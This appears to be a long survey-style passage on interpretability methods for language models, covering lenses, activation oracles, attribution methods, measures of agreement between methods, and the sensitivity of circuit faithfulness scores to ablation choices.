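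A map fitted to predict a model's output can give weight to entries of h that have no effect on that output, while the Jacobian measures each entry's effect. Suppose h has two entries, x and y, and later layers compute the logit of "red" as 2x and don't use y. Suppose also that x and y are always equal in the training text. A fitted map that predicts the logit as x + y will then be right every time on that text, although the derivatives are 2 for x and 0 for y. On an unusual prompt where x = 0 and y = 1, the fitted map predicts a logit of 1, while the Jacobian gives the correct value of 0.

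The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with J set to the identity matrix. Since the residual stream is a sum, the derivative of the final vector with respect to h at the same position equals the identity plus terms for every route through the later layers. The logit lens keeps only the identity, so it differs from the Jacobian lens roughly as direct logit attribution differs from patching. But patching measures the effect of a whole replacement on one prompt, while the Jacobian lens averages the effects of small changes over many contexts. This average can miss an effect that is positive in half of those contexts and negative in the others.

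Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt whose answer is "red", with Mars as an intermediate step, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the network, but later showed "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the steps most often in every set. The tuned lens did worst, finding almost nothing in two of them. However, the tuned lens best matched the model's own next-token distribution at every depth, and the Jacobian lens matched it worst.

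So the ranking reverses when the question changes, and neither test is neutral. The researchers who invented the Jacobian lens designed this comparison, and they consider the lens's poor match with the next token desirable because they want to see intermediate steps. Someone who wants to know how early a model settles on its answer should still prefer the tuned lens. In roughly the first third of the network, however, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from b, which is the same for every input, so the better predictions there don't come from the activation that the lens is supposed to interpret.

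The causal status of the other two lenses is less settled than the formulas suggest. Barez and colleagues write that these lenses are largely not useful for intervention. But Gurnee and colleagues intervened along directions from all three lenses, and on the multi-step prompts the directions from these two changed the output about half as much as the Jacobian directions did. The Jacobian lens also has limits. It names only concepts that fit in a single token, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was informative only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

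### One operation on different units

These differences in output type may be more superficial than they seem. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring tokens, training examples and internal components are the same problem. In each case, a function divides responsibility for one output among a set of units. Researchers compute it with the same techniques, which are removing a unit and measuring how the output changes, taking a gradient, or fitting a linear approximation. Deleting a word, retraining without one document and ablating an attention head are all removals. Integrated gradients and TracIn both sum gradients along a path, which for TracIn is the course of training.

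The parallel extends to the ways these methods fail. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", so that the output is 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so each scores 0. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this by adding the heads in every order and averaging what each contributes. Whichever head comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each scores ½. The same arithmetic applies to two tokens that repeat a name and to two copies of a training document. A researcher who knows about backup heads in circuits should therefore expect a similar problem with duplicated documents, and can use the Shapley value there too.

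Exact Shapley values are harder to compute for some kinds of unit than for others, because they require evaluating every subset of the units. Fourteen tokens have 16,384 subsets, which is manageable for GPT-2 small, but its 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. For training documents, each subset also requires training a new model.

The unified view does not help compare the effect of ablating a head with the effect of removing a training document. Ablating a head measures how this model behaves with a part disabled, whereas removing a document measures how a different model, trained on other data, would behave. A score of 0.4 for a head and a score of 0.4 for a document are therefore not on a common scale, even if the formula is the same. Zhang and colleagues say that the three kinds of attribution differ in perspective, and they argue mainly that researchers should share techniques.

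The case for unification is stronger among methods that score the same kind of unit. Here it draws on earlier work showing that eight methods for scoring input features all approximate the model near one input with a simpler function, and differ only in the region they cover and how they measure error. These differences help explain why the methods disagree. In the earlier example of min(x, 1) at x = 2, the plain gradient describes the function only right around the input, while integrated gradients describes it over the whole stretch from the baseline to the input. Both are correct about their own region, so a researcher who gets two answers still has to decide which region she cares about.

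Many types of output fall outside the scheme because they aren't shares of the model's output, such as a probe's accuracy, a feature dictionary or a sentence. Circuits fit only partly. Zhang and colleagues list the circuit-discovery method ACDC among those that score components by perturbing them. That is a fair description of how ACDC works, but a list of component scores leaves out how the components connect, and showing those connections is the reason for drawing a circuit.

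### Answers in sentences

Results written as sentences are the easiest to read but the hardest to trace back to their evidence. Patchscopes produces them without further training of the model. It takes an activation from the model's processing of one prompt and inserts it into the processing of a second. In one version, the second prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and the activation is inserted at the question mark so that the model names whatever it represents. Barez and colleagues warn that the model was not trained to interpret activations inserted this way, and that its answer may distort or omit what they contain.

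LatentQA, which the same survey describes, trains a model to answer questions about activations, using activations that are each paired with a question and an answer. For example, an activation from an instruction to write with "triumphant hubris" might be paired with a question about the assistant's style and an answer that mentions self-assured victory. Activation oracles extend this method with more varied training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that are fine-tuned copies of the model they interpret. An oracle receives a question and one activation vector for each token of the original input, and generates an answer. The paper distinguishes what the activations represent from what the oracle can put into words, so a concept may be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

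An oracle's correct answer can also mislead. Given the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" and asked which city they represent, an oracle might reconstruct the original words and then answer "Paris" from what it learned in its own training. It would give the same answer even if the model under study had never learned where the tower is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) says that this confound, called text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate, and also reports hallucinations and vague answers. Four changes to the training brought only marginal gains in capability, though they made the oracles considerably more pleasant to use.

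Natural language autoencoders don't need an answer for each training example. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and a smaller squared error earns a higher reward. This reward ties the description to the activation but doesn't ensure that the description is true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems that Anthropic had released. A judge model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the original text out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the original text.

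One of their examples suggests how both can be true. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the passage is about someone's real name, but gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the invented surnames resemble the real one, so they may well help the reconstruction. The explanation is informative as a rough sketch even though all three names are false, but its wording doesn't show which parts to trust. The judge also checked claims only against the text, so it would count a claim as unsupported even if it correctly reported something the model had inferred that the text didn't state.

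True information can also go unrewarded. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the best single guess has the same expected error as before and the description gets no reward. Lek and colleagues propose a reward that depends on the whole range of activations compatible with a description. In three models, training with this reward kept most of the gain in usefulness, and unsupported claims increased less.

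These sentences also come without a measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models fine-tuned to hold a secret word. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. Listing the possible words in advance and having the oracle score each one improved both calibration and accuracy. The result is then a set of scores over known options, much like the output of a probe, instead of a sentence, and the person asking must already know the possible answers.

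## When two results can be said to agree

Two methods almost never return exactly the same numbers, so anyone who says that they agree has chosen a measure of agreement. The choice matters a lot. Suppose that two methods score five words of the Eiffel Tower prompt as follows (the scores are invented):

| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Tower | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| city | 0.20 | −1.5 |
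| located | −0.10 | 0.5 |
| The | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement and turned the answers into six measures. Four of them look only at the top k items of each list. With k = 3 and words ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, the example gives:

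| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists put at the same rank | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ over all five words | 0.9 |
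| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of words in the same order | 0.9 |

Spearman's ρ is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Only "Eiffel" and "Tower" swap ranks, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If we rank the words by signed score instead, ρ falls to 0.5.

None of these measures compares the raw scores, and 24 of the 25 data scientists said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable. The measures also have different chance levels. Two unrelated rankings have a rank correlation of about 0 and a pairwise agreement of about 0.5. Their expected feature agreement is k/n, which is 0.6 here but close to 0 when comparing the top four neurons out of hundreds of thousands.

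For unordered sets, researchers often use intersection over union (IoU, also called the Jaccard index), which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across the two sets. If two sets of size k share m items, their overlap is m/k and their IoU is m/(2k − m). The IoU is lower than the overlap unless the sets are identical or share nothing. The 98% overlap that Liu and colleagues found between neurons from different subsets of GSM8K corresponds to an IoU of 96%.

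### Converting results to a common form

These measures require two lists of the same items. When methods use different units, someone has to convert one or both results, and every conversion loses some information.

Researchers can turn token scores into span scores by adding up the scores of the words in each phrase. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) found that attribution methods agree more about spans than about tokens, partly because one method consistently picked the determiner of a phrase instead of its noun. If one method picks "the" in the phrase "the tower" and another picks "tower", they agree only on the span.

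Adding word scores to get a score for a phrase hides which word scored high, and opposite signs cancel out. It also favours long phrases. A phrase of ten words at 0.05 each ranks above a single word at 0.4 if the scores are added, but below it if they are averaged. Grouping tokens into spans also makes chance agreement more likely, because there are fewer units to choose from. Two random choices match one time in fourteen among fourteen tokens, but one time in five among five spans.

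Researchers can label an MLP neuron with tokens. The neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the few highest-scoring tokens serve as the neuron's label. This label leaves out what activates the neuron, how active it is on a given prompt, and its effects through later layers. If the activation is negative, the neuron lowers the logits of the tokens in its label.

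Heads can be turned into sets of edges, by replacing each head with all its outgoing connections. Suppose one method returns only the edge from head 9.9 of GPT-2 small to the output, and another returns head 9.9. The head has 76 outgoing edges, so after conversion to edges the IoU is 1/76. If we convert the edge to the head it starts from, the IoU is 1. (MIB's weighted edge count puts both results on a common scale of size, but it doesn't compare their contents.)

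A circuit can contain nearly all the expected nodes and still lack the edges, or the few remaining nodes, that the computation needs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient approximation behind attribution patching to edges. For the Mary and John task, it examined the smallest circuit from this method that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning that it recovered none of the model's performance by the paper's measure. The equivalent circuit for a second task reached 51%.

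### Two neuron lists for MacApp

Liu and colleagues, whose software Know-MRI runs several methods on the same input, provide a case small enough to check by hand. They gave Llama2-7B the prompt "MacApp, a product created by", whose answer is "Apple", and looked for the responsible neurons with Knowledge Neurons and FINE. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduced FINE as a way to find neurons for editing facts, and it returns a contribution score and related tokens for each one. These are the top four neurons from each method, where L29.U3216 means neuron 3216 of layer 29:

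| Method | Neuron | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Neurons | L1.U6972 | "elin", "符", "argent" |
| Knowledge Neurons | L1.U4503 | "ederb", "curity", "atos" |
| Knowledge Neurons | L29.U3216 | "Mac", "mac", "Mac" |
| Knowledge Neurons | L20.U7356 | "Warner", "Sony", "companies" |
| FINE | L18.U327 | "Apple", "apple", "Mac" |
| FINE | L31.U3849 | "Harry", "Dick", "Frank" |
| FINE | L29.U3216 | "Mac", "mac", "Mac" |
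| FINE | L29.U3893 | "Apple", "Microsoft", "Canadian" |

The lists share one neuron, L29.U3216, so the overlap is 1/4, or 0.25, and the IoU is 1/7, or about 0.14. A more generous reader could match neurons by meaning and pair L20.U7356 with L29.U3893, since both promote company names. The overlap would then be 0.5.

Even one shared neuron is far more than random choice would be expected to produce. Llama2-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each, or 352,256 in total. Two random sets of four would share 4 × 4 / 352,256 ≈ 0.000045 neurons on average, an overlap of about 0.000011. The observed overlap is about 22,000 times higher.

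But random choice is too weak a baseline, because any two sensible methods will ignore most of the network. If each method simply picked four neurons at random from the 100 most active ones on this prompt, the two would share at least one neuron about 15% of the time. Crude methods can also agree very well in practice. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared methods that each select 30% of the rows in a model's weight matrices, where random selections would have an IoU of about 0.18. On the attention layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the attribution methods had an average IoU of roughly 0.63 to 0.68 with one another, while simple baselines that rank by statistics such as weight size reached 0.72. A better baseline for the MacApp case would be the overlap between FINE's neurons for this prompt and the ones that Knowledge Neurons finds for unrelated prompts.

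Liu and colleagues note that both methods find a neuron that corresponds to the subject of the prompt. They say that the methods therefore corroborate each other, and take this as further evidence that their software is effective.

The evidence is weaker than that, because the shared neuron's label is "Mac", which is part of the subject and so already in the prompt. Two methods that merely react to the words of the prompt could both find it. It is also unclear how the neuron helps the model answer. It most strongly raises "Mac", which competes with "Apple" to be the next token, though it may also raise "Apple" less strongly.

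The other six neurons don't match. Liu and colleagues say this is because FINE uses the unembedding matrix, which relates its neurons more closely to the right answer. But the labels come from the same matrix, so judging neurons by their labels favours FINE. The two neurons in layer 1 have meaningless labels, but they could still affect the answer through the thirty layers that follow, and Knowledge Neurons would count that effect. If similar lists confirm the methods and different lists show FINE's strength, it's hard to see which result would have counted against either method.

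An intervention would be more informative than the overlap. A researcher could set L29.U3216 to zero and check whether the probability of "Apple" falls further than when she zeroes other, equally active neurons. She could then repeat the test on Apple products without "Mac" in their names. If the effect disappears for those products, the neuron has more to do with the name than with the company.

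### A shared token and a shared word

On the same prompt, causal tracing and integrated gradients both single out the token "App". Comparing them requires ignoring the layers in the causal tracing result, since the integrated gradients result has none. The match is also less surprising than it looks, because causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so in the lowest layers only "Mac" and "App" have anything to restore.

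Like patching in the Mary and John sentence, causal tracing scores the vector at a position rather than the word itself. After a few layers, the vector at "App" can also contain information from "Mac", so integrated gradients points to a fragment of the name, while causal tracing quite possibly points to the whole name.

The logit lens and Patchscopes both recover the word "Apple", but Patchscopes does so at layer 27 and the logit lens only at layer 32. Layer 32 is the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own output, so on this prompt it did not recover the answer early. The two results are compatible because Patchscopes lets the model process the activation further. An activation can contain enough information for the model to produce "Apple" without yet pointing towards "Apple" in the output coordinates.

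### The disagreement problem

Researchers worried about conflicting explanations before most of these methods were applied to large language models. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem and measured it for six attribution methods on tables, images and text. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

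The text model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, trained to sort news articles by topic. With k = 11, about a quarter of the words in a typical text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This is less bad than it sounds, because two random rankings of 44 words would put the same word at a given rank only one time in 44, a chance level of about 0.02. Feature agreement has a chance level of 0.25 here, and it reached 0.61 between the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input.

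In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Newer work finds similar conflicts in language models. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two records describe the same thing and then explain the decision. One kind of explanation scores the features of the records, and another gives a change that would reverse the decision. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1, the high-scoring features were often not the ones changed. Claude-4.6 was more consistent. For most configurations, agreement fell further when the explanations used single tokens.

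*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods rank training documents by gradients, by the model's internal states, by text embeddings or by shared words. Rank correlation between the gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The paper also tested how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for pairs of methods from the same family.

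Schoenegger and Roth found that methods that compare gradients directly had negligible rank correlation with a version that corrects for the curvature of the loss, but predicted its pairwise choices well. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking, so low correlation does not necessarily rule out using one method in place of another.

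I doubt this explanation, because a full ranking consists of pairwise choices. Kendall's τ, one of the correlations in the paper, equals 2p − 1 when there are no ties, where p is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order. A more likely cause is that the prediction test fits a separate weight for every test output, and this weight can be negative. Suppose two methods rank the documents identically for half of the outputs and in reverse for the other half. Their average correlation is then zero, but the test can predict every choice. The reversed rankings would mislead a developer who wants to know which documents helped the model, unless she knew which ones were reversed.

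### Three kinds of highlight on the same tests

One can put methods through the same tests instead of measuring how far they agree. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) does this for three types of explanation that normally don't share a unit. Token highlights score single words. Token interactions score pairs of words, one from each part of the input, and span interactions score pairs of phrases.

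The study used two models, BERT and BART, on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and checking a claim against evidence. For each model and task, it computed each type of explanation separately from Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, giving twelve cases in total.

The top span interaction usually contains more words than the top token, which would give it an unfair advantage. Sun and colleagues therefore counted the distinct tokens in the top span interactions and gave the other types the same number of tokens. If the top pair of phrases has five words, it is compared with the top five single tokens.

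| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: comprehensiveness | Whether the prediction changes without the chosen tokens | Tokens best in 7 of 12 cases, token interactions in 5 |
| Faithfulness: sufficiency | Whether the chosen tokens alone give the same prediction | Span interactions best in 7 of 12, tokens in 3 |
| Agreement with people | Match with the words that human annotators marked | Both interaction types generally above tokens |
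| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps a second model predict the first one's outputs | Span interactions best in 9 of 12 |
| Complexity | Whether a few items have most of the total score | Tokens and span interactions generally better than token interactions |

So the preferred type changes with the test, even between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two halves of faithfulness. Sun and colleagues suggest that phrases include context that the model doesn't need for its prediction but that keeps the input meaningful when everything else is removed. These extra words help with sufficiency but hurt comprehensiveness, because they take up places that could go to more important words.

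Some of these wins are small. For BERT on the sentence task, attention-based span interactions scored 78.3% for token-level agreement with people, while randomly chosen spans scored 77.0%. When the test also required the right phrases to be paired, the same explanations scored 57.4% and random pairs scored 33.8%, which is much better evidence that the explanations match human reasoning.

The simulatability result also depends on how the explanation is added to the second model's input. The paper reports nine wins for span interactions, but its detailed results show ten when symbols mark the chosen words in the text and eight when the words are appended at the end. The largest gain it highlights for span interactions is 7.9 points, for BART on the sentence task with Shapley values, but single tokens gained 8.3 points in the same case.

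The matching discards the links between tokens that distinguish interactions from highlights. For example, given the sentences "A man sleeps" and "A man is running", an interaction between "sleeps" and "running" shows that the model compared these words. Once we flatten it into a set of tokens, it is identical to two separate highlights, so a method can't score higher for finding the connection on a test that deletes tokens. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they adjust only for the number of tokens. They also tested no decoder-only models, the type behind most current chatbots.

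The best method can change with the test even when every explanation is a list of token scores. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attribution methods on film reviews. DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness, SHAP on agreement with human annotators, and integrated gradients on simplicity.

### Why agreement isn't proof

Interpretation methods can agree with one another without being accurate. Because there is no benchmark, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) scores each method by how compatible its neurons are with those that other methods find. This can expose an outlier, but the outlier may be right. If three of five methods use similar formulas, they will tend to find compatible neurons and raise one another's scores. High agreement can also result from a developer optimising for it, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*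 (2023) makes agreement between explanations a goal of training the model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, give a clear example of results that agree without being accurate. They trained probes on sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. To check the scores, they changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful".

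For a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28 and did not reliably predict the direction. For a linear probe, all three formulas reduce to (x − baseline) × weight, so the methods agree perfectly because of algebra, and their agreement is no evidence about GPT-2. The methods' scores correlated with the direction of the effects at −0.05, while the probe's raw weights, which had little in common with those scores, reached 0.41.

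The three methods explain how the probe uses the features, and they may be right about that, but GPT-2 may use the features differently. Their agreement would be misleading only if someone took it as evidence about GPT-2, which is what most readers of such scores want to understand.

Two methods can also disagree when both are right. Take a model that computes f = 10x + y, with x = 0.1 and y = 5. The gradient is 10 for x and 1 for y, so x ranks first. Gradient times input gives 1 for x and 5 for y, so y ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because an increase in x would change the output more than an equal increase in y, while y accounts for more of the current output of 6. Krishna and colleagues consistently found strong disagreement between these two methods on tabular data, even for simple models.

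*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share several choices, including the baseline and how they perturb the input. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output number and use units of the same size. The example above would pass this check, and the researcher would still have to notice that a gradient and a contribution are different quantities. If two methods estimate the same quantity for the same model and input, and each gives a stable result when rerun, a conflict means that at least one estimate is wrong.

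## Why published scores cannot be set side by side

Researchers often use the same name, usually "faithfulness", for scores that measure different quantities. One paper may report a faithfulness of 0.9 for a list of words, another 0.9 for a circuit, and a third 0.9 for a sparse autoencoder. All three scores concern how well an explanation matches what the model does, but the explanations aren't necessarily equally good.

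### Three quantities, one word

For token scores, a common test is comprehensiveness, which Sun and colleagues included in their comparison. The researcher removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls:

drop = p(answer, full prompt) − p(answer, prompt without the top words)

For a circuit, the researcher usually does the reverse. She keeps the circuit, ablates everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. If m is the output measure, such as the average logit difference, the usual formula is

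faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the score with every component ablated.

For a sparse autoencoder, she replaces the activations at some point in the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Barez and colleagues list two measures of the result, and file both under "completeness". Unexplained variance is the squared error of the reconstruction as a share of the activations' variance. Loss recovery compares the model's loss, its average penalty for bad predictions, in three conditions:

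loss recovery = (L(reconstructed) − L(ablated)) / (L(original) − L(ablated))

A toy example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a layer's activation has three entries, x, y and z. Entry x is +10 or −10 at random, and no later layer uses it. Entries y and z are both +1 when the right answer is "Mary" and both −1 when it is "John". Later layers need only one of these two, so the logit difference in favour of the right answer is 4 if y or z is left unchanged, and 0 if the researcher replaces both with their average of zero.

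| Explanation | Output lost when she removes it | Output left when she keeps only it | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| y | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| y and z | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The entry y is a perfect explanation by the circuit measure but nearly worthless by the other two. The entry x gives an excellent reconstruction, although the model never uses it. Loss recovery would match the third column, because it also keeps the explanation and discards the rest. If the model needed both y and z, the scores for y would reverse, because removing y would destroy the whole output and keeping only y would preserve none of it.

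Papers on circuits don't all use the same quantity either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness by KL divergence, or how far the circuit's probabilities over the whole vocabulary are from the model's. A perfect score is 0, and there is no upper limit. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the ratio above, but applies it to steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. There, m(nothing) is the score of the unsteered model, so 0.8 means the circuit transmits 80% of the effect of steering.

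Even the ordinary ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it isn't a percentage in the usual sense. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a circuit scores above 1 if it outperforms the full model and below 0 if it does worse than the fully ablated one.

### How the settings change the question

The counterfactual input sets the zero point of the faithfulness scale. In the Mary and John experiment, the model's logit difference was +3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on the counterfactual with the names exchanged. Suppose a circuit gives +2.1 when everything outside it is set to its counterfactual values. Its faithfulness is (2.1 + 3.5) / 7.0, or 80%. If the counterfactual contained three unrelated names instead, m(nothing) would be about 0, and the same output of +2.1 would score 60%. The 80% measures how well the circuit overcomes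 evidence for the wrong name, while the 60% measures how well it produces a preference where there was none.

Loss recovery depends on the ablation in the same way. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.5. If zero ablation raises the loss to 13, the autoencoder recovers 95%. If ablation with averages raises it only to 5, the same autoencoder recovers 75%. (All these figures are invented.)

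The replacement value also determines what counts as part of the task. Averages and counterfactual values preserve what the prompts have in common, such as the need for a name in the Mary and John task, whereas zeros remove it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) therefore recommend zeros for researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and averages for those who take that decision for granted.

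Miller and colleagues showed that a reference circuit is only correct for one kind of ablation. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program instead of trained, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only information about position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with a counterfactual value from another prompt preserves this information, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Replacing it with zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include the edge. The paper that introduced ACDC had run three discovery methods with counterfactual values but evaluated their results against the zero-ablation circuit, and none scored perfectly. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges and evaluated all three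 against the counterfactual circuit instead, which all three recovered perfectly.

The last setting is the output measure. Suppose a model is choosing between two names, and two patches each raise the logit difference by 2. The first raises it from −6 to −4, which moves the probability of the right name from 0.2% to 1.8%. The second raises it from −1 to +1, which moves the probability from 27% to 73%. The two effects are equal when measured by logit difference, but the second is about thirty times as large when measured by probability.

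### Two warnings from 2023 and 2024

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, were the first to test such choices systematically. They ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts and corrupted the subject either with random noise, as causal tracing does, or by swapping in another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They then restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring these outputs peaked clearly around layer 16. Earlier researchers had taken such peaks as evidence that MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve facts. The peak was much weaker with swapped subjects. Depending on how many layers were restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

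The measure changed where the model seemed to do its work. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | By probability | By logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With the same model and prompts, the middle tokens matter more than the last token when noise is combined with logit difference, but less in the other three combinations.

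Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that suppress the right answer. On the Mary and John task, Zhang and Nanda swapped the second mention of the repeated name, which left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no head could score lower than −0.03. They flagged a head only if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect meant below −0.027. Head 11.10, which suppresses the right name, scored −0.022, so they flagged it only when they used logit difference.

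Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping tokens rather than adding noise, and measuring the effect by logit difference. They argued that the model never saw noisy inputs in training, and offered tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism under study. On normal prompts, the heads that copy names gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a swap, the heads kept this pattern with the names exchanged, but under noise they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda didn't conclude that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

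A year later, Miller and colleagues showed that the score of a finished circuit is just as sensitive. They listed six choices that define an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to insert, which token positions to intervene on, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. Of the seven earlier papers they compared, no two made all six choices the same way.

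They then rescored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand for the Mary and John task. The published score of 87% came from ablating nodes at specific positions, using averages as the replacement values. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the ablation was at specific positions. Yet the edge test fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis best, because they had described their circuit as a set of edges. Counterfactual values gave lower scores than averages, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating at specific ones. Averaging over more prompts also raised the score.

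The score also depends on the order of two arithmetic steps. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives the average of 75% and 500%, or 288%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples.

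### What later work changed

Research since then has mostly explained or repaired the ratio. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, look for circuits behind a model's answer to a single question, so they can't rely on averages to hide extreme values. On three multiple-choice questions about marketing, the usual ratio gave 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57 for three circuits. Their replacement amounts to

bounded score = 1 − |1 − ratio|, or 0 if that is negative

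and gives 0, 0.68 and 0. It derives from one of the two faithfulness measures in the benchmark MIB, and treats a circuit that overshoots the model as no better than one that falls short by the same amount.

The bounded score is easier to average, but it still divides by the gap between the model's scores on the original and altered questions. On the first question, that gap was only 0.12 (on a scale of probability differences), so the circuit, whose score was 0.14 away from the model's, got a bounded score of 0. On the third question, where the gap was 0.43, the same error would have given 0.67.

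In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace the extreme values to this denominator. They fitted a separate circuit to each prompt, so each circuit had to fit only one prompt, and the scores still fluctuated. For one prompt, the distance from a perfect score was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 as they allowed more. The worst scores tended to come from prompts on which the full model's own effect was close to zero, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. So Miller and colleagues' outliers are probably less alarming than they looked. But this doesn't explain why the average score changes with the replacement value.

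That problem remains. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored four circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement value. The third, optimal ablation, uses constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

| Circuit | Size | Averages | Counterfactual values | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
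| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
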